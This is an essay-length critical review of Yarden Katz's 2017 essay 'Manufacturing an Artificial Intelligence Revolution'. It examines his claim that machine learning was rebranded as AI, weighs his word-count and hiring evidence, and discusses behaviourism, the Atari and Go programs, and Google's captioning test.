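# Yarden Katz's "Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution" (2017)

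## The essay and the account of AI it disputes

*Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017) is an essay by Yarden Katz, then a fellow at Harvard, about the sudden prominence of the term "artificial intelligence" (AI) in the 2010s. Katz argues that companies, universities and newspapers had begun to use the term for work they previously called big data, machine learning or statistics. He calls this a rebranding and attributes it largely to big technology companies. He also argues that the most celebrated systems of the time embodied a narrow idea of intelligence, and that confusion about what they could do was politically useful.

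*Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution* is dated 27 November 2017 on its title page. Harvard's open-access repository files it as a "Pre-print", a paper that an author circulates without waiting for a journal. Katz's own web page lists it only as "SSRN (2017)", referring to a site where scholars post working papers. Neither record names a journal. The text runs to eighteen pages before the references and is more an argued essay than a conventional study, though it includes some evidence, such as word counts, a table of academics whom companies had hired, and captions that Katz obtained from a Google program. It opens with the popular account of AI's return, then discusses the label, the promises AI's promoters were making, and the systems and the idea of intelligence behind them. Two sections on politics follow. The last section turns to the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who feared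 that people would become "thoughtless" if they came to depend on a science they could no longer put into ordinary speech.

### Katz's route to the subject

Katz had worked in the field he was criticising. The oldest entries in his list of *Publications* are papers on the Semantic Web, a project to describe web content in formal logic so that programs can draw inferences from it. One of them presents Pellet, a program that draws such inferences. In the introduction to his later book, *Artificial Whiteness* (2020), he writes that he worked in academic AI in the early 2000s and noticed how talk about AI changed when the term returned to the mainstream a decade later.

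By then he had moved towards biology. He took his doctorate in MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences with a thesis in molecular biology, *Functional and computational analysis of RNA-binding proteins and their roles in cancer* (2014). Half of it presents a computational method for estimating, from large sets of sequencing data, how much of each variant of a gene's RNA is present in a sample, so he had first-hand experience of analysing big data. At Harvard he belonged to the Department of Systems Biology at the Medical School and to the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. He used the label "artificial intelligence" himself in an author profile from those years, PeerJ's *Yarden Katz*, which lists his scientific interests as the interface between artificial intelligence and biology.

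Katz (2012) anticipated the essay in *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*, an interview with the linguist for *The Atlantic* that he conducted while still a doctoral student. At an MIT symposium the year before, Chomsky had complained that AI had gone back to something like behaviourism, the school of psychology that explains behaviour by reinforcement and sets inner states aside. In the interview he imagines abolishing the physics department and instead feeding endless video of the view from a window into an enormous computer. The computer would predict what happens next better than any physicist could, but nobody would have learned any physics. Katz asked why statistical models had almost entirely replaced the older, logic-based methods in AI. Chomsky answered that the field had reached the point where it could do useful things and had got caught up in its own success.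 Katz's 2017 essay keeps the charge of behaviourism but puts companies, which play no part in Chomsky's explanation, at the centre.

### The return of AI as usually told

The account that Katz disputes begins in 1956, when the mathematician John McCarthy and several colleagues ran a summer programme at Dartmouth College under the new name "artificial intelligence". In their history of the field, *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holme and Tsvetkova (2025) distinguish two approaches that researchers took from the start. In symbolic AI, a program reasons with knowledge represented as explicit statements and rules. Connectionism models thought with neural networks, in which many simple units, loosely resembling nerve cells, pass signals to one another along connections of varying strength.

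Hopes for artificial intelligence were high in the 1960s and 1970s. Katz cites a 1966 memo from MIT's AI group suggesting that a summer's work might produce significant parts of an artificial visual system. As late as 1977, an MIT professor told *The New York Times* that there were "excellent chances" of artificial intelligence by the end of the century. Money and interest then dwindled in the "AI winter", which Katz says is usually dated to the late 1980s, and researchers settled for writing smarter software without making claims about human intelligence. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), a study of company influence on the field, describes several cycles of promise and disillusionment, while the popular version tends to have only one.

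In the usual account, more data, faster computers and better algorithms ended the AI winter. All three affect machine learning, the family of methods by which a program improves at a task by fitting a model to data. To make a program that recognises cats, for example, a programmer gives it a model with many adjustable numbers and a large set of labelled pictures, rather than writing rules for what a cat looks like. The program guesses the labels, measures its error, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce that error, repeating the process many times. Deep learning, which descends directly from connectionism, is machine learning in which the model is a neural network of many layers, each working on the output of the one before.

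In 2012 a deep network named AlexNet won a prominent image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its makers had trained it on graphics processors, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Reinforcement learning also had a revival. It trains a program by rewarding the outcomes of its actions, for example with points in a game. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that combined reinforcement learning with deep networks, beat the Go master Lee Sedol.

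Holme and Tsvetkova tell roughly this story, but they give new algorithms less credit than the popular version does. They think the ability to run old methods on vastly larger data sets mattered more. This brings them closer to Katz, who also thinks the methods were old.

Katz calls the standard story misleading because it treats "AI" as the name of one continuous project that went dormant and then revived. He says the name has meant different things at different times. In the 1970s it referred mainly to symbolic methods; in the 1980s neural networks got much of the press attention; by the 2010s people used it mostly for the statistical analysis of big data. Researchers' aims have shifted as well. In a footnote, he also complains that practitioners have written many of the field's histories and tend to present it as steadily progressing. In *Artificial Whiteness* he also questions the "AI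 winter", reporting that the Pentagon has steadily funded projects under the heading of artificial intelligence from the 1960s to the present.

His other objection concerns computing power. *Wired* had credited the breakthroughs to "post-paucity computing", meaning that processing power was no longer scarce. Katz points out that people had explained an earlier boom in the same way. In 1988 Seymour Papert, who had written a well-known book with Marvin Minsky on the limits of simple neural networks, discussed the new enthusiasm for connectionism. He described the purely technical account of it as a version of Snow White's awakening in which powerful computers and clever algorithms make the prince unnecessary. Papert accepted that computing power played some role, but he also wanted a sociological explanation. He suggested that connectionism had a "cultural resonance" for people drawn to behaviourism.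 Connectionism and behaviourism both concentrate on a relation between inputs and outputs, learned by correcting errors, with little concern for what happens in between.

The parallel is good up to a point. An explanation that people offered too early can still be right later, and AlexNet's reliance on graphics processors is a fair sign that hardware had become decisive by 2012. But while faster computers can explain why image recognition improved, they cannot explain why people who had called their work machine learning began to call it AI.

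### The argument, premise by premise

Katz does not number his claims. Put in order, they come to this:

1. "AI" has no fixed meaning, and people can stretch it to fit nearly any advanced computing of the day.
2. Technology companies helped to attach the label to data analysis that already existed, by hiring academics, opening AI laboratories and dominating public discussion.
3. The celebrated systems rest on a narrow, behaviourist idea of intelligence and come nowhere near human thought.
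4. Confusion about their powers helps to justify rule by metrics and market policies.
5. So the "AI revolution" was in large part manufactured.

The conclusion depends most on the claim about companies, because a change in what "AI" refers to proves little by itself. Scientific terms often change their reference for innocent reasons. If statistical methods began to solve problems that AI researchers had always cared about, such as seeing or playing board games, calling those methods AI would be ordinary usage. To show that the change was manufactured, Katz needs to show that someone who stood to gain from it promoted it.

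Katz is less clear about how hard corporations pushed. He writes that they "helped manufacture" the revolution, "partly" by hiring academics. Those claims are measured, but he also refers to a "rebranding campaign", which suggests a plan. In DigiLabour's *AI, whiteness, and capitalism*, an interview given after his book came out, he spreads the responsibility more widely. He says academics use "AI" as a new label for work they were already doing under names like "big data", because it brings them funding and new research centres.

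The claim about intelligence serves a different purpose. If the new systems really had come close to human thought, that would largely explain the excitement, whoever had chosen the name. Katz has to rule this out to show that the revolution was hollow. He needs the claim much less for the milder conclusion that companies had commercial reasons to promote a name for something that was also advancing.

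The argument here also combines two claims, that the systems are behaviourist in design and that they are far from human thought, but the first does not establish the second. A program might learn everything by reward and still become very capable. Katz himself notes that in some kinds of reinforcement learning the program forms internal representations that the behaviourist B. F. Skinner might have rejected as "mentalistic". He objects to people who present reinforcement as the recipe for all intelligent behaviour.

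Katz's conclusion could stand without his political claim. He takes the phrase "governance by the numbers" from the legal scholar Alain Supiot, who uses it to mean ruling people through imposed metrics, rankings and benchmarks. The link to AI is that the systems need some number to maximise, so enthusiasm for AI in a field such as science creates a demand for numbers that measure good science. Even if Katz were wrong about this, companies might still have relabelled their work to attract staff or investors. Nor would his being right rule out that the label came back on merit and was put to political use afterwards. The political claim adds a possible motive for the relabelling, and it is plainly also why he cared enough to write the essay.

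### Two common simplifications

Some retellings are blunter than the original. In one, from *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of the *Journal of Social Computing* edited by Ben Green, technology firms perpetuated "The AI Revolution" in the early 2010s, and it "is not a real revolution". A reader could easily take this to mean that AI research had made little progress.

Katz makes a narrower claim. He denies that the systems had come near human thought and that technical progress was enough to account for the boom. He writes that the new popularity of deep learning and reinforcement learning "merits an explanation beyond increased computing power", which leaves room for computing power to explain part of it. He accepts that formal models can usefully capture some aspects of thought and that pattern recognition is profitable, citing Microsoft researchers who estimated that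 a gain of 0.1% in the accuracy of click prediction could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Still, the word "manufacturing" in the title and a first sentence in which AI is "supposedly" remaking the world make it easy to read the essay as making the stronger claim.

The other simplification concerns when the rebranding began. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) describes a "deliberate move to rebrand" machine learning as AI and traces it to the success of deep learning on ImageNet, the image collection behind the contest that AlexNet won in 2012. The paper cites Katz's graphs, but Katz reads them as showing that mentions of "artificial intelligence" in academic and media sources surged in the late 2000s and increased most sharply in 2013.

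Other evidence supports the earlier start. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* cites a 2008 letter in which the editor of the computer science journal *IEEE Intelligent Systems* observed that corporations already viewed the term favorably again, though he warned that another AI winter might come in the 2010s. In 2012, before the steepest part of the rise, Katz said in his interview with Chomsky that probabilistic and statistical models had largely taken over "the field that calls itself AI now".

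These dates support Katz's argument less than they first seem to. The rise began in the late 2000s, so AlexNet's success in a 2012 contest did not start it. But the sharpest increase came in the year after AlexNet, which fits the standard account. And if academic AI had already adopted statistical methods by 2012, some of the people who came to say "AI" when they meant machine learning were following the field's own usage rather than corporate marketing.

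## The claim that existing work was renamed "AI"

Katz's charge of rebranding holds only if the work stays much the same while its name changes. A team that replaces an old statistical model with a deep network has changed its method, whatever it calls the result. Hype is also distinct from rebranding, because it exaggerates what a technology can do and can occur under any name. Holme and Tsvetkova recall that in 2011 the consulting firm McKinsey was already promoting big data as "the next frontier for innovation, competition, and productivity".

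The clearest case of rebranding in Katz's writing comes from *Artificial Whiteness*, which describes how the Global Big Data Conference, a large business meeting that began in 2013, became the Global Artificial Intelligence Conference within a few years. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng claimed on Twitter that AI could now automate pretty much anything a normal person can do in less than one second. Ng later softened the claim, which was hype rather than rebranding, because it would have been just as inflated with "machine learning" in place of "AI".

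The new name need not be false, either. Pankaj Mehta and the other physicists who complained of a "deliberate move to rebrand" machine learning define it as "a subfield of artificial intelligence" in the introduction to *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists*. If they are right, calling a machine-learning system AI just uses a broader name, like calling a cardiologist a doctor. But that doesn't explain why so many people who had been content with the narrower name switched to the broader one at about the same time.

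### What Katz counted

To support this claim, Katz counted the yearly mentions of "big data" and "artificial intelligence" from 1980 to 2016 in Factiva, a commercial archive of news and business publications. One graph covers all the archive's sources, academic and media. The other covers only *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, which represent the general and the business press. In these two newspapers, mentions of "artificial intelligence" surged in the mid-1980s, started rising again only in the late 2000s, and peaked after "big data" had already become popular. Katz also quotes a technology executive who wrote in 2014 that a few months earlier the phrase had "suddenly started being tossed around presentations, blogs, headlines, seminars".

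Katz does not adjust these raw counts for growth in the number of articles. An archive that takes in more publications every year will contain more mentions of almost anything. But that growth would raise the counts for both terms together, and it could not produce a slump after the 1980s. The sources are also fixed in the graph of the two newspapers. Both graphs use a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up is a tenfold increase, so a rise that looks steep is hard to attribute to newspapers printing more articles. Dividing by the number of articles would probably change the size of the surge but not its direction.

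A more serious problem is that the counts measure how often people used a phrase, not what they meant by it. An article about AlphaGo and an article that calls an ordinary sales forecast "AI" each add to the total. If existing work was renamed, writers should have switched from one term to the other while describing the same sort of project. The only way to check is to read a sample of the articles, and Katz does not report doing so. The order in which the two terms rose fits his account, but it would be the same if AI had come into fashion after big data for unrelated reasons.

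Katz's figures for NIPS, the leading machine-learning conference (since renamed NeurIPS), are better suited to the question. He calculated the percentage of papers from 1987 to 2016 that contain the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the abstract or main text. That percentage roughly doubled between 2005 and 2015, an increase that the conference's growth cannot explain because the figure is a share of all papers. The papers also come from one research community, whose members were using the term more often even though, as Katz points out, they had not taken up traditional AI subjects such as knowledge representation.

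Still, a paper counts even if it mentions the phrase only once in passing, and the graph's vertical axis stops at 35 per cent, so even at the peak about two-thirds of papers did not use it. Reference lists could also inflate the figure, because machine-learning researchers publish at venues such as the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics. Katz's description suggests that he excluded the references, though he does not explain how he separated them from the text.

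By Katz's own account, the sharpest increase in mentions of AI at NIPS started in the 2000s, before the surge in the media. This is awkward for his argument because it suggests that researchers were warming to the term before companies had made it fashionable. His best answer is that companies were already involved in the conference. He notes that Google, Facebook and Twitter were funding it before mentions of AI peaked there, and in *Artificial Whiteness* he dates sponsorship by companies such as Google, Microsoft and IBM to 2006 at the latest. But early sponsorship is weak evidence that the companies influenced the authors' vocabulary, since a company can fund a conference simply to recruit there.

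The last piece of evidence is a table of eleven researchers whom companies recruited from universities to head AI laboratories. Six went to Google (Katz also lists one of them under Twitter), two to Uber, and one each to Apple, Facebook and Amazon. Katz gives the number of NIPS papers each had co-written by 2016. The counts range from 5 for Craig Boutilier to 58 for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, with a median of 21. Katz acknowledges that the list is a "subset" and that the number of papers is a "crude indicator" of shared interests with the NIPS community.

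The table has no comparison group. It does not show how many heads of AI laboratories came from other backgrounds, or how often companies had hired machine-learning academics before they called the laboratories "AI". Katz also does not give the dates of the appointments, so the table cannot show whether the hiring came before or after the surge in media coverage. But Katz only wants to show that when big companies opened "AI" laboratories, they put people in charge who had spent years on machine learning, and eleven cases at firms of this size are enough for that.

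*Artificial Whiteness* makes the stronger claim that many of these researchers would not have called themselves AI researchers before they moved. A list of conference papers is not enough to support this, because it does not show what people called themselves. Sebastian Thrun, one of the eleven, had directed Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory before joining Google, so the label was almost certainly not new to him.

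### Companies, newspapers and universities

Companies opened laboratories, hired people to head them, and began to pay for doctoral fellowships in AI. The clearest case of renaming came in 2018, after the essay was published. Katz reports in the book that Google changed the name of its whole research division from "Google Research" to "Google AI" while making clear that its usual activities would continue. This fits the definition of rebranding almost perfectly. But it happened five years after the steepest rise in mentions of AI, so it shows a company joining the trend and is little evidence of how the trend began.

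Katz mostly infers the companies' motive from their interests. Start-up staff interviewed for *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) give more direct testimony. "Just including a small amount of AI gives you a marketing edge," one said. Another described a feedback loop in which firms announce that they use AI, get good results from the announcement, and so encourage other firms to announce it too, whether or not they use any. However, these are small companies that followed the fashion some years after it started. In addition, a participant who called AI a buzzword that venture capitalists like to hear mentioned big data and machine learning alongside it. If investors liked all three terms, the wish to please them does not explain why AI prevailed over the other two.

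*Automating Ambiguity* (2022) examines the close ties between the most influential machine-learning research and large technology companies, and argues that computing power gives these companies and a few rich universities an advantage. This makes it more plausible that companies could have changed how researchers in a field described their work. But a company can influence which problems researchers work on without caring what the work is called.

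Katz says the press "largely played a cheerleading role". His evidence is thin. He cites a few headlines, such as "Facebook's Race to Dominate AI", that present the hiring of academics as a contest in a booming field, and an earlier article of his own about science journalism. He also complains that journalists embraced academic entrepreneurs as the heroes of a revolution without questioning its terms or timing.

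In the book, Katz adds a note listing ten pieces from *The Guardian*, published between 2015 and 2019, as examples of what he calls propaganda. He concedes that some outlets also ran sceptical articles, including one in the same paper about "magical thinking". Several of the ten are pessimistic. One headline compares humanity to children playing with a bomb, and another reports the economist Joseph Stiglitz's warning of a more divided society. Katz includes them because writers who dread AI and writers who welcome it both treat it as a coherent and powerful force. That is a fair observation about the coverage, but counting both kinds of article as propaganda makes the charge very hard to refute, since an article would have to reject the term "AI" itself to escape it. Katz also picked all ten pieces himself from one newspaper, so they are not a representative sample.

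Katz has a better example of the press renaming work "AI" without a technology company's involvement. In 2018 Carlos Benitez-Quiroz and colleagues published a statistical model that they claimed recognises emotions better than people do. They called their method a "machine-learning" algorithm and never mentioned AI. According to Katz, it was based on a technique from the early twentieth century and used neither neural networks nor an especially large data set. *Harvard Business Review* nevertheless covered it in an article on how AI was "getting more emotional".

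The essay has little on universities beyond the hiring table, but the book has more. In 2017 Katz's own Berkman Klein Center shared a $7.6 million grant with the MIT Media Lab to study the "ethics and governance" of AI. The money came from a fund whose backers included Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and Pierre Omidyar of eBay. Katz writes that the centre then reoriented itself and its scholars "rebranded themselves as AI experts". He describes the same thing happening across the academic world, with copyright lawyers taking up "AI and copyright" and journalists "AI and fake news". He was well placed to observe this at Berkman Klein, but he names no one there who did it and does not compare anyone's research before and after.

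The sums elsewhere were much larger. MIT raised a billion dollars, including $350 million from Stephen Schwarzman, the head of the investment company Blackstone, for its Schwarzman College of Computing, which opened in September 2019. Stanford started its institute for human-centred AI in the same year with funds from Google and McKinsey, among others. Seven of its first nineteen "distinguished fellows" worked for Google or Microsoft. Katz takes these as further cases of universities rebranding AI. They show companies and universities working closely together under the new label, but a billion dollars can pay for a lot of new work, which is not strictly rebranding even if it has a new name. The AI Now Institute at New York University is closer to a case of rebranding. Its founders had belonged to Data & Society, a centre that studied the social effects of "big data", and they went on to study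 similar questions about "AI".

Ben Green's introduction to *Technology Ethics in Action* confirms the general picture. Green lists three university initiatives on the subject that began in 2017: AI Now, the Harvard and MIT project, and one at Princeton. He also cites an analysis of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, which found two from 2014 and sixteen from 2018. Nearly all of this came after the sharp rise of 2013. At least in their work on ethics and policy, the universities were adopting a label that was already popular. The grants help to explain why they did so, but cannot explain how the label became popular.

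### Intent, and the possibility of a breakthrough

This evidence doesn't show that anyone planned the change. Katz has no internal memo, marketing brief or former employee's account of the decision. Labels in this field also change quickly. Holme and Tsvetkova note that "data science" became the established term for such work only around 2010. If statisticians came to be called data scientists without a campaign, their work could have come to be called AI in the same way.

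Katz's argument can hold even if nobody planned the renaming, though. If companies, researchers and editors each gained something from the new name, they could have adopted it separately, and the companies would have benefited just as much. Katz would then have to give up the word "campaign", and "manufactured" would lose some of its force. Money was part of the term's appeal from the start. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, points out that McCarthy and the other scientists who introduced "artificial intelligence" in 1955 did so in a proposal for research funding.

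The renaming could also have an innocent explanation, that advances in deep learning justified the term "AI". Katz has a good answer to the simplest version of this explanation. People also applied the label to projects that did not use deep learning, such as the model for recognising emotions, and an advance in neural networks cannot have improved a method that does not use them.

The breakthrough may still have made the "AI" label worth adopting. When one method succeeds conspicuously, people working on related methods have a reason to associate their work with it, and their sponsors have a reason to let them. On this view, the breakthrough and the rebranding were parts of the same process. The evidence fits this view at least as well as it fits Katz's, in which companies were the main force behind the rebranding. To tell which is right, someone would have to track many projects over the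 years and record when each changed its name, when it changed its methods, and who funded it.

### Michael Jordan's version, and others

Michael I. Jordan, a computer scientist and statistician at UC Berkeley, noticed the same relabelling but was much less troubled by its politics. His article "Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet" appeared on Medium in spring 2018, a few months after Katz's essay, and in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in June 2019. The Computing Community Consortium (2018) discussed it on its blog in May 2018. Jordan wrote that a confluence of ideas and technology trends had "been rebranded as 'AI' over the past few years", and that researchers in statistics and optimisation now "find themselves suddenly called AI researchers". Jordan describes other people applying the new name to researchers, whereas Katz said in a later interview with DigiLabour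 that academics adopt it themselves because it brings in money.

Jordan saw the injustice largely as a failure to credit statistics and optimisation for the ideas that companies were using. By the turn of the century, firms such as Amazon already relied on machine learning to detect fraud and predict supply-chain needs, and none of that work had set out to imitate human intelligence. Jordan proposed an intellectual remedy. In *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article "Artificial Intelligence"*, the computer scientist Barbara Grosz (2019) takes the most important point to be the need for an "engineering discipline" for fields built on data and learning, whose systems "should be built to work as claimed".

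In a note in *Artificial Whiteness*, Katz objects that Jordan never questions whether AI is a coherent idea or asks which political forces profit from its rise, and merely offers to "switch the letters" and call it IA, for "intelligence augmentation". This is a little unfair. According to the Computing Community Consortium's summary of the article, Jordan wanted the public to consider AI, intelligence augmentation and "intelligent infrastructure" together, which is more than a change of name. Jordan's history also helps Katz's case, because it shows that companies were doing the work well before the label returned, but it suggests that the work was valuable whatever people called it.

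Jordan later moved some way towards Katz's concerns. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, argues that the dominant vision of AI tends to concentrate power and resources "in an engineering elite". It criticises the goal of building autonomous machines that outperform people, and that criticism applies whether or not existing work was renamed "AI".

In *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists*, Mehta and colleagues cite both Katz's graphs and Jordan's remark in a passage that credits machine learning with "immense scientific progress" and then describes the "massive public relations effort centered around Silicon Valley" that went with it. They see no conflict between the progress and the publicity. They object to the term "AI" because it "mixes aspirations with reality" and confuses statistical ideas with what people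 ordinarily mean by intelligence. They also call the rebranding "deliberate", but this is less well supported, since graphs of word counts cannot show intent.

Jonnie Penn's "Algorithmic Silence", an article in *Technology Ethics in Action*, takes the claim in a more political direction. It builds on Katz's essay and argues that the pursuit of automation systematically extracts human labour. The volume grew out of a working group at the Berkman Klein Center, and all the contributors regularly attended the group's weekly meetings between 2017 and 2020. Penn's article therefore shows that the essay had readers close to where Katz wrote it, but it is poor evidence of wider influence.

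By 2025, the term "AI" was used so loosely that Rehak proposed the name "Zeitgeist AI" for a usage in which it can mean big data, statistics, apps, robots or the internet in general. Rehak cites a 2022 German report which found that public bodies often described projects as AI-based when they ran on conventional software. Rehak finds the same vagueness in politics, science and business, and observes that calling something AI "signals modernity", which would give government offices as much reason to use the term as technology companies have.

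## Whether the systems marked a scientific break

Whether the revival of the name "artificial intelligence" was justified depends on what the new systems could do. Much of Katz's evidence that they were far from human thought was fair in 2017 but is now out of date. His complaint about who decides what counts as a correct answer is less dated.

### Papert's explanation

Katz models his argument on Papert's *One AI or Many?* (1988). Papert rejected the purely technical account of the 1980s boom because the influential demonstrations ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". In one of them, a tiny network he nicknamed Exor took 2,232 repetitions of a training cycle to learn to tell whether two inputs, each a one or a zero, were different.

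Papert's "sociological explanation" was that connectionism benefited from the fashions of the time. The public had heard of supercomputers with many processors working at once, which made a brain-like machine seem plausible, even though the demonstrations did not use such supercomputers. Neuroscience was exciting, and the networks seemed biological. He also saw a general turn from "hard-edged rationalism" towards holistic ways of thinking.

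Katz simplifies Papert's argument by linking the "cultural resonance" to behaviourism. Papert gave supercomputers a cultural role, not a technical one, and he used "cultural resonance" to describe the turn to holism, which he described as historically the opposite of behaviourism. He does call connectionism "behaviorism in computer's clothing", but in a separate part of his essay.

More importantly, Papert's argument doesn't transfer to the 2010s, because AlexNet did need new hardware. Papert also warned that neural networks "scale very badly", which was a reasonable worry at the time. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019), larger data sets could not easily fix the networks' limitations until the mid-2000s, when a few new algorithmic approaches produced networks that kept improving as their data sets grew.

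Katz is still right that the idea was old. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016), a critique he relies on heavily, observes that deep learning often uses the same learning algorithms as the neural networks of the 1980s. But getting an old method to work on problems it could not handle before is a scientific change, even without a new idea about the mind.

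### What researchers were doing

Cockburn and his co-authors also measured the change by using keywords such as "neural network" to sort 95,840 publications from 1990 to 2015 into symbolic systems, robotics and learning. After 2009, the number of learning papers in fields outside computer science more than doubled in seven years, reaching just under half of all AI publications. In medicine, learning papers rose from 231 in 2004–2006 to 516 in 2013–2015, while robotics papers rose only from 69 to 83.

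This is better evidence than counts of the phrase "artificial intelligence", because most of the keywords name methods, so calling an old project "AI" would not have put it in the learning category. But authors could have started describing ordinary statistics as "machine learning", and the category is much broader than deep learning. The figures show that learning methods spread, but not how well they worked.

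The growth after 2009 also came overwhelmingly from outside the United States, with American researchers catching up later, which fits poorly with an account centred on Silicon Valley. But Cockburn and colleagues agreed with Katz that the systems were far from human thought. They described the recent advances as mostly confined to narrow tasks, such as recognising faces or playing Go, and far removed from human subjective intelligence and emotion.

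*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) is a more promising successor to *One AI or Many?*. It traces the rise of deep learning to benchmarking, the practice of comparing methods by their scores on shared tests, and argues that this streamlined research but discouraged exploration of anything except larger versions of the same approach. A sociological explanation of this kind is compatible with the progress being real.

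### The charge of behaviourism

Katz's best case for the behaviourist label is DeepMind's program for playing Atari video games. The program receives the pixels on the screen and chooses an action, and training adjusts its network to raise the total score. When *Nature* published the work, an accompanying article warned of "superstitious behavior". Katz recognises the phrase as a reference to B. F. Skinner's 1948 paper on pigeons, which Skinner thought had come to act as though their movements brought them food. DeepMind's slides also presented reinforcement learning as the framework for "solving" intelligence.

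The behaviourist label fits this program's training well. Its learning algorithm is "model-free", meaning that it learns which actions lead to reward without learning to predict what will happen next in the game. The label fits AlphaGo less well, because AlphaGo searched ahead through possible moves before choosing one. Katz objects that the rules of Go were "hard-coded symbolic knowledge" in AlphaGo. That is a fair answer to DeepMind's talk of a blank slate, but built-in rules are hardly a sign of behaviourism. Google's captioning program, which Katz also discusses, learned from sentences that people had written and received no rewards. If it counts as behaviourist too, the word means little more than learning to match inputs to outputs.

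Katz's concession about internal representations in reinforcement learning applies to deep learning generally, because a network can form such representations even if its trainer ignores what happens inside it. Lake and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers used the internal features of image-recognition networks to predict nerve-cell activity in the visual cortex of people and macaques.

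### Atari and Go

DeepMind trained the same design separately on 49 Atari games, and it reached human level or better on 29. It did badly at Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must then get inside before time runs out. After 924 hours of play, it scored less than a tenth as much as a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. Katz based his remark that people could beat the system at games that need longer-term plans on this comparison.

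Katz leaves out that, by 2016, newer versions of the network had reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score, as Lake and colleagues report in the same passage. But these versions still learned slowly. One scored under 3.5% of the professional's score after two hours and about 46% after 231 hours. In an informal trial, two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play and matched the professional within about 20 minutes. People start with an advantage because they already know about ice, birds and falling into water, while the network has to learn to see from scratch. Lake and colleagues regard that prior knowledge as a large part of what the machines lacked.

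Lake and colleagues also argue that the trained network could not pursue a new goal without retraining, whereas a person who has learned Frostbite can try to lose as quickly as possible or to beat a friend by just a few points. Katz extends this argument to AlphaGo, saying there was no reason to expect it to play well on a board of a different size. Neither he nor Lake and colleagues tested these changes, but both predictions were plausible given how the programs worked.

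Engineers removed several of the limits within a few years. In 2019 DeepMind introduced MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and Atari games. It had no built-in copy of the rules and instead learned to predict the consequences of its moves. KataGo, a Go program from the same year, used a single network for boards of different sizes. In 2021 EfficientZero beat the human average across a standard set of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play, though an average can hide failures on individual games. Designers still fixed each program's goal in advance, so the objection about flexible goals still applied.

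### Seven photographs

For his own test, Katz ran Google's "Show and Tell" captioning program on photographs whose meaning depends on history or politics.

| Photograph | Caption from the program |
|---|---|
| A Palestinian lifts his shirt at a checkpoint to show an Israeli soldier that he is unarmed | "a group of people standing on top of a snow covered slope" |
| US marshals escort Ruby Bridges, a six-year-old Black girl, to a desegregated school in 1960 | "a group of men standing next to each other" |
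| A family tries to pull an Israeli soldier off a Palestinian boy | "a group of people sitting on top of a bench together" |
| Palestinian Muslims pray outside a mosque in protest | "a crowd of people standing around a parking lot filled with kites" |
| Black men in apartheid South Africa line up for passbooks | "a black and white photo of a group of people" |
| A 1960s cigar advertisement uses a woman as an ashtray stand | "a black and white photo of a woman wearing a tie" |
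| A staged scene shows a couple's unequal housework, with the woman in the background | "a woman sitting on a couch with a laptop" |

The Bridges caption leaves out the child, whom anyone can see without knowing any history. It also misses why the men are there, which a viewer can understand only by knowing something about school segregation. Katz is mainly interested in the second failure, but most of the seven captions also contain mistakes that a viewer can spot without historical knowledge, such as mentioning snow at the checkpoint and kites at the mosque when the images show neither.

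The program's design helps to explain such bland sentences. In *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014), one network turns the image into a list of numbers, and a second uses the list to produce a sentence word by word. The probability of a caption *S* for an image *I* is the product of the probabilities of its words, p(Sₜ | I, S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁), each of which depends on the image and the preceding words. Training raises the probability of captions that people wrote, and the program then searches for a sentence with a high probability. A phrase that suits thousands of photographs is likely to receive a high probability.

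Katz picked the photographs himself to counter the flattering examples that Google liked to show. That is a legitimate way to prove that a system can fail badly, but seven images and one program are too few to show how often such systems fail. He also has no human baseline, though Vinyals and colleagues had one for ordinary pictures. On a standard set of 1,000 photographs, their program scored 59 for word overlap with human captions, while people scored around 69. A person who described only what was visible and did not recognise Bridges might mention only some men in suits and a little girl. That caption would be better than the program's but would also leave out the history.

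Katz argues that more training data would not solve the problem. He says the Bridges photograph is not an example of a "type" that a program could extract from captioned images, because nobody can sort photographs into ever finer categories until one fits Bridges's first day at school. He is right about the captions Google used, since most came from workers who described what was visible, and a program would learn very little about segregation from any number of them.

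But a program, like a person, can learn history from sources other than captions. Later models learn from huge amounts of text as well as images, so they can connect a child, some marshals and a school with what they have learned about 1960, without needing a special category for that combination. The Bridges photograph is now a poor test because it is so famous. A model that names Bridges may have learned the picture and the name together, so an unpublished photograph from the same week would be a much better test.

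His worry about types has some support from *Polytropos* (2026), which tested how five models describe 374 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty. It turned each description back into an image and compared the result with the original photograph. Viewed on their own, the reconstructions were recognisable as the recorded culture 55% to 59% of the time, against 52% for the real photographs, but only 0.49% were identifiable as the specific object. The descriptions usually kept the type without enough detail to identify the object, though some loss is inevitable when a picture is put into words. The models also lost the recorded culture about as often as museum curators did.

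### What has been overtaken

Models released since then make far fewer elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to answer correctly every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

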